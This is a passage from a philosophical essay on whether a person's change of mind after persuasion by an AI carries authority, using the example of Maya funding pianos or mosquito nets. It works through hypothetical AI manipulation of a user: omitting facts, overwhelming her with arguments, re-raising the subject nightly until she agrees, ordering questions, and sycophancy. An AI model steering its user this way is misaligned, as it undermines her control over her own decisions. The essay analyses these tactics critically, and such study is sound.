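Leaving things out is more serious. Suppose everything the AI said was true, but it didn't mention that a government program was about to supply nets to the same districts. Maya had no reason to expect the omission. Dworkin's contrast between deception and true information doesn't settle her case, because the AI used true information to give her a false picture. Nobody can mention everything, so leaving something out isn't wrong in itself. It becomes manipulative when the AI omits a fact because knowing it would have changed her mind. The AI should then tell her what it omitted and ask again, and if she still wants nets, the omission no longer matters much.

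The AI may also have chosen an argument because it would work on Maya in particular. It has read years of her letters and knows that she hates contradicting herself. A good teacher tailors explanations too, but she wants the student to see why something is true and would drop an explanation if she discovered it was wrong. A persuader who only wants agreement would keep using it as long as it worked. Both might say the same words to Maya, so reading a transcript of the evening wouldn't be enough to tell them apart.

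An AI can also overwhelm a person with the number of its arguments. Maya raises a doubt, and two seconds later the AI gives her five good replies that would take her an afternoon to check. By midnight she has raised twenty doubts and checked none of the replies, and she gives in. Mele's idea of bypassing fits this case badly, since the AI engaged her reasoning all evening, though too fast for her to keep up. Christman's original test fits better if being overwhelmed counts as something that inhibits self-reflection. Ammann's criterion also fits better. Maya could have stopped at any time, but stopping may have felt like admitting she was wrong. The AI could have sent her its two best points in writing and given her a week to reply.

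### Methods that would have worked for any conclusion

Carlsmith considers whether manipulation might differ from persuasion in using methods that would have worked whatever their content. If a fiery orator can convince people of anything, the fact that he has convinced someone of a particular view is no reason to accept it. Hypnosis and Elsa's cult look bad by this standard, since the cult could presumably have made its members love the accordion.

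Carlsmith gives two kinds of counterexample. People become attached to their home towns and families largely regardless of their merits. A woman who loves Lisbon because she grew up there would have loved Oslo if she had grown up there instead, but nobody concludes that her love of Lisbon isn't hers. Maya's love of pianos might well have been a love of violins if she had had a different teacher at six, so the test would discredit her love of pianos too.

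Other ideas capture people through their content. A doctrine might teach its followers that doubt is the first symptom of corruption. Once they believe it, every objection seems to confirm it. A persuader couldn't get the same effect with an unrelated doctrine, so this one passes the test, though it may leave people less able to think for themselves than any orator could.

Carlsmith adds that the usual reason for distrusting an all-purpose method, that it doesn't track the truth, isn't available to people who deny that there is an independent truth about values. They could still object that such a method lets the persuader settle the outcome regardless of what the other person thinks. That objection wouldn't apply to the woman from Lisbon, since nobody was using her childhood to lead her to a conclusion.

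The argument about distance passes the any-conclusion test, because it couldn't have persuaded Maya to collect stamps. It is less clear whether the AI passes. Most people hold enough conflicting beliefs that a well-informed AI could probably find a conflict to support an argument in any direction, and experimenters have already used AI to move people in opposite directions. The AI might have noticed that Maya believes in not letting down people who rely on her, and used that belief to persuade her to buy twice as many pianos. If that argument would have convinced her just as easily, then the AI's choice of argument explains her order better than her views on children or schools do.

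## The view that it depends on who controls the reflection

An AI that could have argued Maya into either nets or more pianos helped decide which order she gave, even if everything it told her was true. For some people, this is the only problem. They think the authority of her order depends on who controlled the reflection behind it, meaning who chose the arguments and their sequence and decided when to stop.

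### Berlin's warning

In *Two Concepts of Liberty*, a 1958 Oxford lecture, the political philosopher Isaiah Berlin described how the harmless-looking wish to be one's own master can become an excuse for tyranny. A man who gives in to a craving may feel afterward that he wasn't in control of himself, so it seems natural to say that he has a rational self that ought to rule and a lower self that ought to obey. Someone who claims to know what the rational self wants can then bully the actual man and say that he is carrying out the man's real wishes.

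Berlin grants that it is sometimes justifiable to force people to do things, for the sake of public health for example, that they would do anyway if they were more enlightened. He also mentions Mill's case of a man about to cross a bridge that is going to collapse. If there is no time to warn him, a bystander may hold him back. But Berlin objects to telling people in such cases that they have freely chosen what someone forced on them. He calls it a "monstrous impersonation" to equate what a person would choose if he were different with what he actually chooses.

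If an AI moved Maya's money to nets because of a forecast and told her it had only done what she really wanted, it would be guilty of this impersonation even if the forecast was correct.

### Persuasion and control

Someone who trusts informed reflection can reply that Berlin's tyrants ignore what people say they want, whereas Maya's AI waited for her to say what she wanted. The AI persuaded her but didn't coerce her, because she could have told it to drop the subject and buy another piano, and it would have done so.

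The reply is right about coercion, but Berlin, drawing on Kant, argues that a reformer also degrades people when he deceives them for their own benefit or steers them toward goals that only he can see. An honest argument about distance does neither, since Maya could see where it led. If a friend had made the same argument over dinner and Maya had then told her AI to buy nets, hardly anyone would question the order.

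The situation is different when the persuader also carries out the order. An AI that would rather buy nets normally has to buy pianos, because it needs Maya's permission to do anything else. If it can get that permission by persuading her, the requirement restrains it much less.

The power to decide when to stop is the easiest to calculate. Suppose the arguments are so evenly balanced that each conversation leaves Maya favoring nets or pianos with equal probability, whatever she thought before. The AI raises the subject every evening and stops as soon as she orders nets. The probability that she does so within n evenings is

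1 − (1/2)^n

The chance of at least one order for nets is 50 percent after one evening and about 97 percent after five. Although none of the conversations is biased, the AI gets its way because it treats every order for pianos as provisional and accepts the first order for nets as final.

The order of the questions can matter just as much. Suppose Maya is also considering scholarships. Comparing two options at a time, she prefers nets to pianos, pianos to scholarships, and scholarships to nets. An AI steering her toward nets can first ask her to choose between pianos and scholarships, then compare the winner, pianos, with nets. An AI steering her toward pianos would start with nets and scholarships, then compare the winner, scholarships, with pianos. The AI determines the result by choosing the order, even though Maya answers every question honestly.

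*Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) defines being in control as being able to set plausibly attainable goals and reliably achieve them. If an AI carried out all of Maya's orders perfectly but determined what she would order, she could reliably achieve goals but not set them.

Surgeons also persuade people and then act on their consent, and this usually seems fine. But a patient can see another surgeon or talk it over with his wife, and the surgeon doesn't keep pressing him every evening until he agrees. If the surgeon earns a fee for each operation, the patient has more reason to get a second opinion.

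### What agency law requires

The law has long dealt with people who advise someone and also act for her. The American Law Institute's *Restatement (Third) of Agency* (2006), a summary of American agency law, defines an agent as someone who agrees to act on a principal's behalf and subject to her control. The agent must be loyal to the principal and may not take a material benefit from a third party for what he does on her behalf.

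Suppose Maya's purchasing agent is a man named Victor, who secretly earns a commission from a net manufacturer. He makes the argument about distance, she finds it convincing, and she tells him to buy nets. Under section 8.06, her consent excuses his conflict of interest only if:

- He acted in good faith when he obtained it.
- He disclosed all the material facts that he knew, or should have known, would reasonably affect her judgment. He may leave out facts that she has indicated she already knows or doesn't want to know.
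- He otherwise dealt fairly with her.
- She consented to a specific act, or to a specified type of act that one could reasonably expect in the ordinary course of the relationship.

According to *Stockholder Ratification Doctrine*, a text on company law, full disclosure followed by knowing and uncoerced assent "cleanses" an otherwise disloyal act. Victor has disclosed nothing, so Maya's consent doesn't excuse him, even if his argument was sound. Lange (2026), in *AI Alignment and Fiduciary Obligation*, gives the similar example of a trustee who invests trust funds in a venture she personally profits from. She breaches her duty even if the venture succeeds, because the wrong is the conflict of interest behind her decision.

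This does not mean Victor should go back to buying pianos. Section 8.06 determines whether he has wronged Maya, not whether she has really changed her mind, and another section requires agents to follow their principal's lawful instructions. He should tell her about the commission and ask again.

Under another American Law Institute rule, an agent's authority ends when circumstances should lead him to conclude that the principal would no longer assent to what he is doing. Suppose Maya tells Victor that she now finds the piano purchases indefensible, then leaves on a long trip without giving a new order. He should stop buying pianos, but she hasn't authorized him to buy anything else. A forecast of what she would want can therefore end his permission to do one thing without giving him permission to do another.

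### What carries over to AI

Much of this carries over. Before it sends the money, Maya's AI can tell her that it raised the subject, what it left out, and whether its developer gains from the purchase. The requirement of specific consent also seems right. If Maya agreed years ago to terms of service that let the AI "improve her priorities", that shouldn't count as consent to what happened that evening.

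But disclosure may come too late. It protects a principal by letting her judge the agent's conflict of interest by her own standards, and the AI may have just changed those standards. If it admits after the conversation that it always favored nets, Maya may be glad it did, because she now favors them too. It should tell her before it makes the argument, while she still loves pianos and can decide whether to hear it from someone else.

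An AI may also have no interest to disclose in the ordinary sense. *Governing AI Agents* (2025) finds limited, though growing, evidence that AI agents pursue self-interest, the main source of trouble with human agents, but adds that this doesn't guarantee they consistently act in the user's best interests. An AI whose training makes it favor nets earns no commission, and it may not be able to report that leaning accurately. Maya should still want to know about the leaning, since it could affect which arguments she hears, just as Victor's commission could.

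Human agents also have a reason to be loyal that AI systems lack, because courts can penalize them for disloyalty. Lange places the duties on developers because they control how an assistant behaves. On his account, a developer takes on these duties when it designs an assistant that presents itself as acting for the user and invites her to rely on it. The developer must then eliminate any conflict of interest if it can, and otherwise keep the conflict from affecting its judgment. If it can do neither, it must stop the activity.

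Lange thinks neutralizing a conflict of interest is harder with AI than with a financial adviser, whose commission is separate from her advice. If a developer trains an assistant partly to keep users coming back, that aim shapes the advice itself, and disclosing it doesn't remove it. *Who Does Your AI Work For?* (2026) lists refusing to serve the user as another possible response to a conflict. For Maya, a milder version might be enough. The AI that argued for nets could leave the purchase to a different system, one with no stake in her answer, which would ask her to confirm the order.

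### Who might be in control

Maya can also bias the process if she controls it herself. She might ask only for arguments that support what she already wants to do, or stop as soon as she hears one that flatters her. Her AI might make this worse through sycophancy, the tendency to affirm a user's views. Lange explains that sycophancy comes from training AI systems on human ratings, because raters reward affirmation, and that it arises however the developer makes its money. Maya could end up hearing her own half-formed opinion repeated with better arguments. Still, people have always been free to reflect badly, and a conclusion she reached this way would be hers in a way that one arranged by the AI might not be.

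If the AI controls the reflection, it can bias which topics come up, what evidence Maya sees, and how each option sounds. It also decides what counts as an instruction. Suppose she says at midnight that nets might be better after all. An AI inclined to buy nets could treat this as an instruction, while one inclined to buy pianos could treat it as thinking aloud.

The developer shapes the AI before Maya talks to it and can change it later. Some of the developer's interests are commercial. *Generative AI Advertising as a Problem of Trustworthy Commercial Intervention* (2026) reports that, as of May 2026, ads could appear below ChatGPT's answers for some users of its Free and Go plans. The paper found no publicly documented system that auctioned places for sponsored content inside the answers, where it would be harder to notice.

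Users can sometimes undo a commercial bias. *Just Ask for a Table* (2026) tested twelve models that favored sponsored products and found that adding a request of about thirty tokens removed the bias in all of them. The paper treats harmful sponsored products as an exception that still calls for policy. The request also helps only people who know to make it, and Maya has no reason to suspect that anyone is sponsoring a moral argument.

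A developer can also have moral convictions. *AI Agents and the Law* (2025) argues that an AI agent falls short of the loyalty required of a human agent if it puts the developer's idea of harmlessness above the principal's benefit. It raises the same concern about secret instructions from the company that deploys the agent. Developer staff who sincerely believe that distance makes no moral difference would gain nothing when Maya buys nets, but their belief could affect what millions of people hear about charity.

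A state that regulated every assistant could influence even more people. Berlin quotes the German philosopher Fichte, who thought education must work so that people "will later recognize the reasons" for what their educators are doing now. The state could seek the same kind of agreement without forcing anyone, by requiring assistants to raise doubts about some values and never about others. It could then cite its citizens' agreement as proof that it had been right, but the agreement would prove little because the state had arranged the reflection that produced it.

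### Whether democratic control would help

If neither developers nor officials should decide alone which values an AI promotes, perhaps everyone it affects should have a say. Steingrüber and Baum (2025), in *Justifications for Democratizing AI Alignment and Their Prospects*, examine the argument for this, including a warning from the philosophers Iason Gabriel and Geoff Keeling that aligning AI with a given moral scheme may lead to "unjust value imposition or even domination". The argument runs roughly as follows:

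1. Reasonable people disagree about values, and nobody can show with certainty whose values are correct.
2. A developer therefore can't justify building its own values into an AI by showing that they are correct.
3. The AI nevertheless subjects users to those values, even if they don't share them.
4. A procedure that gives everyone affected a say could justify the AI's values politically, though not by showing that they are correct.

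Steingrüber and Baum think the most promising version of the argument is about coercion. They imagine an assistant that refuses to buy meat for its user. The refusal may restrict what she can do, even though the assistant doesn't command her to do anything. Whether this amounts to coercion depends on her alternatives. If she can easily use another AI or go to the shop herself, the assistant coerces her no more than a vegan supermarket does.

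Steingrüber and Baum find further difficulties with the argument. A democratic procedure has rules of its own, such as equal votes, which some of the people affected may reject. People who disagree deeply may also agree on too little to guide an AI. Steingrüber and Baum suggest combining expert judgment with public participation, at least for some uses, and adding safeguards against AI monopolies and against systems that all have the same values.

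The argument about coercion doesn't apply to Maya's case, because her AI didn't refuse her anything and she could have gone on buying pianos. Anyone who thinks the AI imposed values on her has to explain how someone can impose a value by persuasion.

The point about alternatives does apply to her, however. The first AI has less control over what she hears if she can take the argument about distance to another AI with different leanings. But a second opinion will be much like the first if every assistant leans the same way.

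A vote also can't settle whether Maya's new value is her own. Suppose 80 percent of voters want AI systems to raise the argument about distance with people who give to charity. That might entitle a developer to build such a system, but Maya may be one of the other 20 percent, and even if she isn't, the vote wouldn't show that she controlled her own change of mind.

### Yudkowsky's safeguards

Yudkowsky faced the problem of control on the largest possible scale, because he wanted a superintelligent AI to act on the extrapolated volition of all humanity. He thought that the programmers of such an AI deserved no larger vote than anyone else. But he admitted that they have to choose the first definition of volition, and that different definitions might lead to different results. His 2004 paper proposes several limits on their power:

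- **No forced answers.** If people's wishes are too chaotic to extrapolate, the young AI leaves the problem pending and calls a programmer, suspends itself, or shuts down.
- **An off switch but no steering wheel.** The programmers may stop the project before the AI is irrevocably in motion, but they may not adjust the outcome to suit themselves.
- **Few attempts.** If one definition fails, they may try another, but Yudkowsky suggests about three tries. Choosing freely among n outcomes gives someone log₂ n bits of influence, so three tries give about 1.6 bits and sixteen would give 4.
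- **A Last Judge.** Someone chosen for tolerance and broad-mindedness might look at the predicted outcome and answer only yes or no. Yudkowsky wasn't sure whether this would be necessary.

The judge's answer is limited to one bit because a judge who could ask for changes might keep asking until the future matched his own tastes. But even a veto can do harm. Yudkowsky points out that most abolitionists of 1800 would have recoiled from interracial marriage if they had seen the America of 2000. If one of them had been the Last Judge, he might have vetoed a better world.

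Maya could use smaller versions of these safeguards. She could let her sister read the conversation and block a large transfer for a month, but not redirect the money. She could also insist that the old order stands whenever she ends a conversation early. Limiting the AI to three attempts would help only a little. In the example of the evenly balanced arguments, an AI that stops at the first order for nets still succeeds within three evenings seven times out of eight. If Maya fixes the number of conversations in advance and decides only after the last one, its chance falls back to one half.

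Yudkowsky had another way to keep the AI from talking people into things, which was to have it not argue at all. He wrote that an AI acting on humanity's extrapolated volition would have "no moral authority", and that people should invent their own philosophies rather than ask it for answers. But an AI that silently acts on what people would want comes close to what Berlin feared. Yudkowsky's defense is that people's present decisions count for something in the extrapolation, and that the AI would probably provide emergency help and a few background rules rather than run anyone's life. A personal assistant seems less dangerous if it argues openly and waits for an order.

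### When well-meaning AIs corrupt values

Suppose Maya chooses the topic and the date of her decision. The AI is honest and has no stake in the outcome, its developer earns nothing from nets, and the public has approved the arrangement. Things could still go wrong. Chin and colleagues note that people can lose control without any AI gaining it, and Wei Dai, a longtime writer on AI safety, has described how AIs trying to help could accidentally corrupt people's values.

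Dai compares human values with image classifiers, programs that recognize what is in a picture. Classifiers work well on ordinary pictures but make absurd mistakes on "adversarial examples", pictures altered to cause such mistakes. Human values may likewise work well in familiar situations but give almost random answers elsewhere. AIs could put people in unfamiliar situations by giving them new powers faster than their moral thinking can keep up, or by offering pleasures that part of them can't resist. An AI could also use arguments to put a person in such a situation, even at the person's own request.

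Suppose Maya asks an AI for the most convincing case for changing what she funds. The AI drafts ten thousand arguments and shows her the one she is most likely to accept. An argument can convince her because it is good or because it relies on a mistake she can't see. The AI searched only for what would convince her, so even without intending to mislead her, it may well have chosen one that relies on such a mistake.

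One objection is that there may be no fact for a person's values to get wrong, whereas a classifier can be wrong about a picture because there is a fact about what the picture shows. Dai answers that it doesn't seem right to treat almost random reactions as someone's real values. This answer is persuasive for very strange choices, such as whether to shut down a computer game that has accidentally evolved creatures that seem sentient. It is less clearly relevant to Maya, who is choosing between pianos and mosquito nets and understands both.

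People also have some natural protection. If a man's grand theory of society implies that he should kill a whole class of people, he may have a gut feeling that the theory is wrong. Reflection can in turn correct gut feelings. Dai accepts that the two can check each other but doubts that they would withstand a powerful search for persuasive arguments. Such a search could look for an argument that satisfies both.

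A careful AI would then face a dilemma, because it needs to ask Maya what she wants when it isn't sure, but its questions may change what she wants. It may be unable to do much for her if it avoids every risk of this, but despite trying hard not to, it may corrupt her values if it isn't cautious enough.

Maya's AI may not be able to protect her from other people's AIs either. Dai observes that manipulation is comparatively easy for an AI to learn, because the AI can check whether the target has accepted the new value. Defending someone requires telling manipulation apart from useful information and discussion, and it is unclear how to do that. An AI that tried to protect Maya from manipulation might have blocked the argument about distance.

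### Letting the idealized person choose

A defender of idealization can reply that an idealized person chooses her own experiences and doesn't have to listen to whatever an AI presents. She has the experiences she thinks will help her reach correct views, when she feels ready for them. If an idealized Maya thinks she should visit a malaria ward before judging, she visits one. A man who thinks waterboarding is acceptable for questioning prisoners can find out what it is like rather than just reason about it. If the person herself chooses, there is less reason to worry that someone else is controlling the result.

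This is a good reply to the complaint that an idealized person would be too sheltered to judge real life, but it is less successful at settling who controls the reflection. Somebody still has to define the idealization, including what the person knows when she makes her first choice. She also has to decide which experiences are safe before she has had them. If a novel would turn an altruist into an egoist, she may not find this out until she has read it and no longer objects to the change.

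The actual Maya is in a weaker position. She has limited time and can't undo an experience she later regrets. But she can still borrow the idea by asking the AI for a list of things to read, places to visit and people with different views to talk to, instead of its best argument. She can then choose from the list herself. Since the AI would be writing the list, she should add a few names of her own, perhaps starting with the piano teacher whose letter she read twice.

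## Whether reflection leads to one answer or many

Suppose Maya takes charge of her own reflection. She visits the piano teacher on Monday and a malaria ward on Thursday, reads critics of both causes, and makes up her mind on Sunday. If she would have reached the same decision after seeing the ward first, and every other careful route would also have led her to the same values, it would matter much less which route she took or who planned it. A biased guide could waste her time, but he couldn't change the values she reached unless he stopped her from reflecting carefully. If careful reflection can lead her to different values, however, the guide helps decide which ones she adopts.

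Anyone who says that informed reflection reveals what Maya really wants assumes that it would reveal only one thing. The other views, based on her current commitments, how she came to hold them, or who was in control, don't require this assumption.

### Several ways to be consistent

Maya believed that letting a nearby child die to save the price of a piano is wrong, that buying pianos instead of saving distant children is fine, and that distance makes no moral difference. She can accept or reject each belief, which gives eight combinations. If the two cases differ only in distance, accepting all three beliefs is contradictory, and so is accepting only the one about distance, which leaves six combinations. A rule to change her mind as little as possible narrows these to three, each of which gives up exactly one belief. The rule doesn't determine which of the three is right, so Maya still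 has to judge which belief she is least sure of.

Philosophers call the state in which a person's principles and judgments fit together "reflective equilibrium". Baumgaertner and Lassiter (2023), in *Convergence and Shared Reflective Equilibrium*, list four things a person can do when a principle clashes with her intuition about a case. She can ignore the intuition, set the case aside for later, change the principle, or tolerate a larger mismatch between the principle and her judgments about cases. They imagine Tweedledum and Tweedledee, who start with the same views and consider the same cases. When a principle and an intuition conflict, Tweedledee ignores the intuition and Tweedledum changes the principle. Both have followed the method of reflective equilibrium correctly, but it doesn't guarantee that they will end up agreeing.

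Baumgaertner and Lassiter also simulated communities of such reasoners. Every individual reached an equilibrium, but the members of a community seldom converged on just a few equilibria. Giving the reasoners the same starting rules, the same intuitions or similar ways of handling conflicts reduced the divergence but didn't reliably prevent it. Baumgaertner and Lassiter suspect that real communities agree largely because their members influence one another. If so, Maya would learn less than she might hope from finding that all her friends also favor nets.

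Results from a different model are more encouraging. In Freivogel (2023), in *Does reflective equilibrium help us converge?*, a simulated agent adjusts its commitments and its theory in turn, trying to raise a score:

Z = 0.55A + 0.35S + 0.10F

Here A measures how well the theory accounts for the commitments, S measures how systematic the theory is, and F measures how close the commitments stay to the ones the agent started with. In one example, the agent starts with these judgments:

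- A judge must not frame an innocent person to save five hostages.
- A bystander may divert a trolley so that it kills one workman instead of five.
- Nobody may push a man off a bridge to stop the trolley.

The judgments about the judge and the bridge fit the principle that one must let five people die if saving them requires killing one, but the judgment about diverting the trolley does not. With the weights above, the agent adopts the principle and decides that the bystander may not divert the trolley after all. Freivogel notes that adopting a different theory can also resolve such a conflict.

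Over many thousands of simulations, Freivogel found that reflection didn't lead to a single result, but it increased agreement and limited where agents could end up. The weights matter, though, and Freivogel chose them because they tended to produce complete equilibria. That reason doesn't show that a person should give her starting commitments a weight of only 0.10. If Maya gave hers 0.50, her love of pianos would presumably be much harder to dislodge.

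Both models are very simple. Freivogel's agents mostly reasoned about seven abstract sentences linked by random arguments. The simulations show that a careful method can lead to several end points, but not how often people using it would reach different ones.

### The order of arguments

Reflection is path dependent if its outcome depends on the order and manner in which a person encounters arguments and experiences. In Carlsmith's example, someone meets Suzy, who loves the Stoics, is keen on cryptocurrency and is about to start a medical residency. He moves to Delaware with her, reads Seneca and starts spending his time with libertarians. If he had met somebody else that year, he might now care about different things.

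A defender of idealization can reply that this man has missed whatever he would have learned from the other person. The more serious worry is that even if he eventually learned all of it, the order in which he learned it could change his conclusions. Suppose Maya accepts every principle she hears unless it contradicts one she has already accepted. On Monday the piano teacher convinces her that she owes most to people who have come to rely on her. On Thursday a doctor tells her that money should go wherever it does the most good, and she rejects this because it conflicts with the teacher's principle. If she had met the doctor first, she would have heard the same two arguments but accepted the doctor's principle and rejected the teacher's.

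If Maya is careful, she will reopen Monday's question on Thursday, which should remove many effects of order. But by then she may have grown fond of the teacher or promised her a piano, and what she accepted on Monday may have influenced what she read on Tuesday. Some of these effects will fade as she keeps thinking, but others may build on each other.

### Who chooses the process?

If different processes lead to different values, a defender of idealization could say that only the best process counts. Carlsmith considers three ways of deciding which process is best: independently of the person's attitudes, by her actual attitudes, or by her idealized attitudes.

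Reflecting with full information is the obvious candidate for a process that anyone should use, whatever their attitudes, because it prevents mistakes about means and leaves nothing more to learn from the world. But if Maya's present knowledge can't tell her which of two things to value for its own sake, it isn't clear why more facts would. Defenders usually add other improvements, such as vivid imagination, empathy and calm, but each needs a justification. Maya needs a reason, for example, to trust what she wants when calm over what she wants when agitated. Defenders could borrow standards from subjects that have right answers, such as the preference for simple theories in physics. But physicists may prefer simple theories because the truth about nature is often simple, and this gives Maya no reason to want simple values.

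It is also odd to give authority to whatever values a person would have with full information. Carlsmith asks whether someone deciding whether to have his dog put down should consult a version of the dog with a brain the size of a galaxy. If that seems silly, we need to know why a version of Maya with a brain that size should have any more authority over Maya.

Perhaps, then, Maya's actual attitudes should choose the process. She may trust conversations with her sister and distrust anything she decides after midnight. Yudkowsky takes this approach in part when he appeals to the people we wish we were. Carlsmith raises three problems with it:

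- **She may be torn about the process too.** Maya might trust her sister on some days and spreadsheets on others, depending on the weather or what she had for breakfast.
- **Her views about the process get a special status.** Suppose Maya wants her beliefs to be consistent and also loves pianos. If the wish for consistency always wins, someone has to explain why it isn't just one more thing she cares about.
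- **Those views become immune to criticism.** Some people would choose a process that leaves them ignorant or deceived for good. Even a sensible person may learn that her favorite method would make her give up something she cherishes, and conclude that the method is at fault.

Maya can't solve the last problem by using the process she would choose if she were idealized, because she would first have to decide how to idealize herself. Similarly, a group that can't agree on a voting method gets no help from being told to adopt whichever one the best voting method would select.

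### Self-ratification

The circle is harmless if some process is self-ratifying, meaning that a person who went through it would approve of it by the values it gave them. Suppose Maya reflects in some way, comes out caring about nets, and then judges that she should have reflected in just that way. Her approval may seem to be all we could ask for.

Carlsmith thinks too many processes can pass this test. If he could brainwash someone into wanting to fill the world with paperclips, he could probably also get that person to regard the brainwashing as "seeing the light". The victim would then sincerely approve of the process, because it had led him to the goal he now thinks matters most.

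A person can also come to approve of either of two opposite changes. Maya might fully endorse her new values after an evening with the AI, or the opposite values after a month with the piano teacher, so her approval couldn't show which influence to trust.

Failing the test doesn't prove much about the resulting value either. Elsa, who came to love jazz in a cult, can condemn what the cult did to her and still keep her love of jazz.

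One could demand more checks on the reflection process. Carlsmith imagines ten copies of himself thinking for a thousand years, taking only steps that another ten copies would endorse after a thousand years of their own. But he can't see why it should be ten copies rather than a hundred, or why the second group shouldn't be checked too. A person can stop adding checks when she runs out of time or patience, but a theory on which the process determines what is valuable for her needs a better reason to stop there.

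### Comparing whole lives

Perhaps a single adviser could settle the matter by living every life that Maya might lead and then comparing them. In the mid-1990s two philosophers argued that no adviser could do this fairly. Sobel (1994), in *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being*, called the full-information approach "unworkable", and Rosati published her criticism a year later. They differ in detail, but the argument runs roughly like this:

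1. To compare two lives fairly, an adviser has to know what each is like for the person who leads it.
2. She can learn this about some lives only by experiencing them.
3. Experiencing one life can change how she experiences the next. After forty years among pianos, she won't see a malaria clinic as someone who had always worked there would.
4. She could forget each life before starting another and recover all the memories at the end. But she would then look back from a standpoint unlike any she had while living those lives, and remembering a life from there may be very different from living it.
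5. So no single standpoint allows her to compare all the lives fairly.

Rosati's version, as Norlin explains it, contrasts choosing a life with choosing an ice cream flavor. Picking licorice over peach leaves a person's tastes unchanged, but choosing between a life of sympathetic attention to others and a life of resolute obtuseness also means deciding which sensibilities to develop. An adviser who could fully appreciate both lives would have to be so adaptable that she had no personality of her own from which to prefer either.

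Shemmer (2011), in *Full Information, Well-Being, and Reasonable Desires*, accepts the argument against the usual statement of Railton's view but thinks one version of the view avoids it. Norlin replies that Rosati has shown only that trying to imagine such an adviser leads to vexing problems, not that one is impossible. He also points out that the argument is about advisers who know everything, so it wouldn't apply to one who knew only as much as Maya is capable of knowing.

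This second reply seems stronger, and it becomes more persuasive if we also stop requiring the adviser to be infallible. *Against utilitarianism*, a forum post that reconstructs Sobel's argument, objects that one can invent situations in which any moral system might err, so this requirement would rule out far more than ideal advisers. A commenter on the post imagines Alice and Bob, who each live for one day. Alice reads a good book while angry baboons beat up Bob, and nobody has to live both days to know which is better. Another commenter suggests that if some well-informed versions of a person recommend one life and others recommend another, the two lives may not be comparable.

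Sobel himself later defended idealization as a way of getting a more accurate picture of one's options. An adviser whose picture is incomplete can still be well worth hearing if it is better than Maya's. But there could be many such advisers, each with different gaps in her experience, so this defense doesn't guarantee that Maya gets one answer.

*Well-Being and Changing Preferences* does not use the comparison. It holds that how good a life is for someone depends on how she feels about it while she is leading it, not on how she would have felt about it if she had never led it. This is an attractive answer to critics who condemn a happy life from outside. It helps less with Maya's order, because she might be glad of her life whether she was devoted to pianos or to nets, and the AI can spend the money only once.

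### A committee of ideal selves

Horne (2022) argues in *Too many cooks* that idealization can add to a person's options as well as remove them. It removes the option of drinking a glass of petrol that someone has mistaken for gin, but it adds eating a kiwi to the reasonable choices of someone who has never heard of kiwis and would love them. Horne's main example is Greenie, who wants to protect the environment and also wants health, friends and interesting work. Fully informed versions of her might become a conservationist, a marine biologist, a climate scientist, a green-technology banker or even an eco-terrorist.

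Likeness to the actual Greenie may not single out one ideal self, though it seems a natural standard. It could depend on how many of her values survive, how strong they are or how long she has held them, and several ideal selves might be equally close. Horne also objects that people idealize because their present views may be mistaken, so closeness to those views is a strange way to choose.

The ideal selves could vote instead. The 2012 forum post *Ideal Advisor Theories and Personal CEV*, by crazy88 and a co-author, describes a parliament of simulated selves that start from different times in a person's life, develop along different paths, and then vote and trade with one another. No member has to live every life, so most of Sobel's objections don't apply. The post proposes the parliament as a way for an AI to learn what someone values, not as a definition of value, so some errors are acceptable.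 But somebody still has to decide which selves get seats. Choosing them at random might produce "a vote by the mad" if most of the lives a person could lead would drive her insane.

The voting rule can matter as much as the members do. Suppose seven ideal Mayas rank three uses of the money:

| Number of ideal Mayas | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | Nets | Pianos | Scholarships |
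| 2 | Pianos | Scholarships | Nets |
| 2 | Scholarships | Pianos | Nets |

If only first choices count, nets win with three votes. The Borda count here gives two points for a first choice and one for a second, so pianos win with nine points, while nets and scholarships get six each. The seven Mayas might also disagree about which rule to use.

Horne suspects that some voting rule could overcome the technical problems, but worries that its result would mean little to the actual person, who could hardly work it out and might not care about it. He proposes instead that a person should do what one particular ideal self would want her to do, the one she would choose to be if she knew about all of them. This fits well with Carlsmith's idea that people partly create their values by choosing them. But the choice Horne describes is still hypothetical, since nobody can survey all their ideal selves.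 If Maya's AI acted on a prediction of which self she would pick, it would again be relying on a forecast instead of an order.

### The case for convergence

Careful reflection may still lead people to similar answers. Many disagreements rest on factual mistakes, and people who keep reflecting can return to arguments they dismissed too quickly. Carlsmith allows that very different procedures might reach much the same conclusions if people followed them far enough. Freivogel's finding that reflection increases agreement modestly supports this possibility.

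Reflection might also converge at first and then diverge. With ten more years to think, Maya might reach similar conclusions by most routes, while versions of her with vastly enhanced minds might each reach conclusions that none of the others could follow. In that case, moderate idealization would be a better guide than unlimited idealization.

Maya's possible selves may agree about what to rule out even if they don't fully converge. Carlsmith doubts that many of his own possible selves would want to eat as many bricks as possible or fill the universe with helium. He compares them to people who can't agree on a voting procedure but all reject one under which everybody loses horribly. Maya's careful selves may disagree about nets and pianos, but almost all would refuse to fund the charity that has two years' worth of undelivered nets in its warehouse.

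### Betting on convergence

Some people would say that Maya should act as though reflection converges even if she doubts it. If it does converge, she loses something important by keeping her present views. If it doesn't, no outcome is better than another, so she loses nothing by deferring to reflection.

A reader of Carlsmith's essay rejects the second half of this argument. Someone with firm convictions can lose a great deal by giving them up for the somewhat arbitrary result of a procedure that she doesn't understand well. Let p be the chance of convergence, G what Maya would gain by deferring if reflection converges, and L what she would lose if it doesn't. Deferring is the better bet on average only if

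pG > (1 − p)L

The argument for always deferring assumes that the loss, L, is zero. If p is 0.3, G is 10 and L is 5, the expected gain from deferring is 3 and the expected loss is 3.5, so she should keep her convictions.

This objection seems right for a person who already knows what she cares about. People who are very unsure have less to lose, although Carlsmith thinks they too might reasonably be cautious about which kinds of reflection they try. Maya could also defer on some questions and not others. She could defer to further reflection about how to compare two malaria charities, which she has never thought about, while protecting her conviction that children should have music.

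### What follows for authority

If every careful process led to the same values, "what Maya really wants" would have a clear meaning, and her order for nets would be good or bad evidence of it. The history of her change of mind would then matter mainly as a sign of whether she was moving toward those values. The decision would still be hers. Bob's refusal of the feeding tube binds his doctor even if every better-informed version of Bob would accept it. Similarly, convergence would make the AI a more reliable adviser but would not permit it to buy nets before Maya asked for them.

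If careful reflection didn't converge at all, one AI could truthfully tell Maya that some well-informed version of her would buy nets, and another could say the same about pianos. Neither would give her reason to think its choice was the one she really wanted. The authority of her order would have to come from something else, such as her present commitment, how she reached it, or her control over the process. Her old order wouldn't automatically have more authority, since her love of pianos also came from one path among many.

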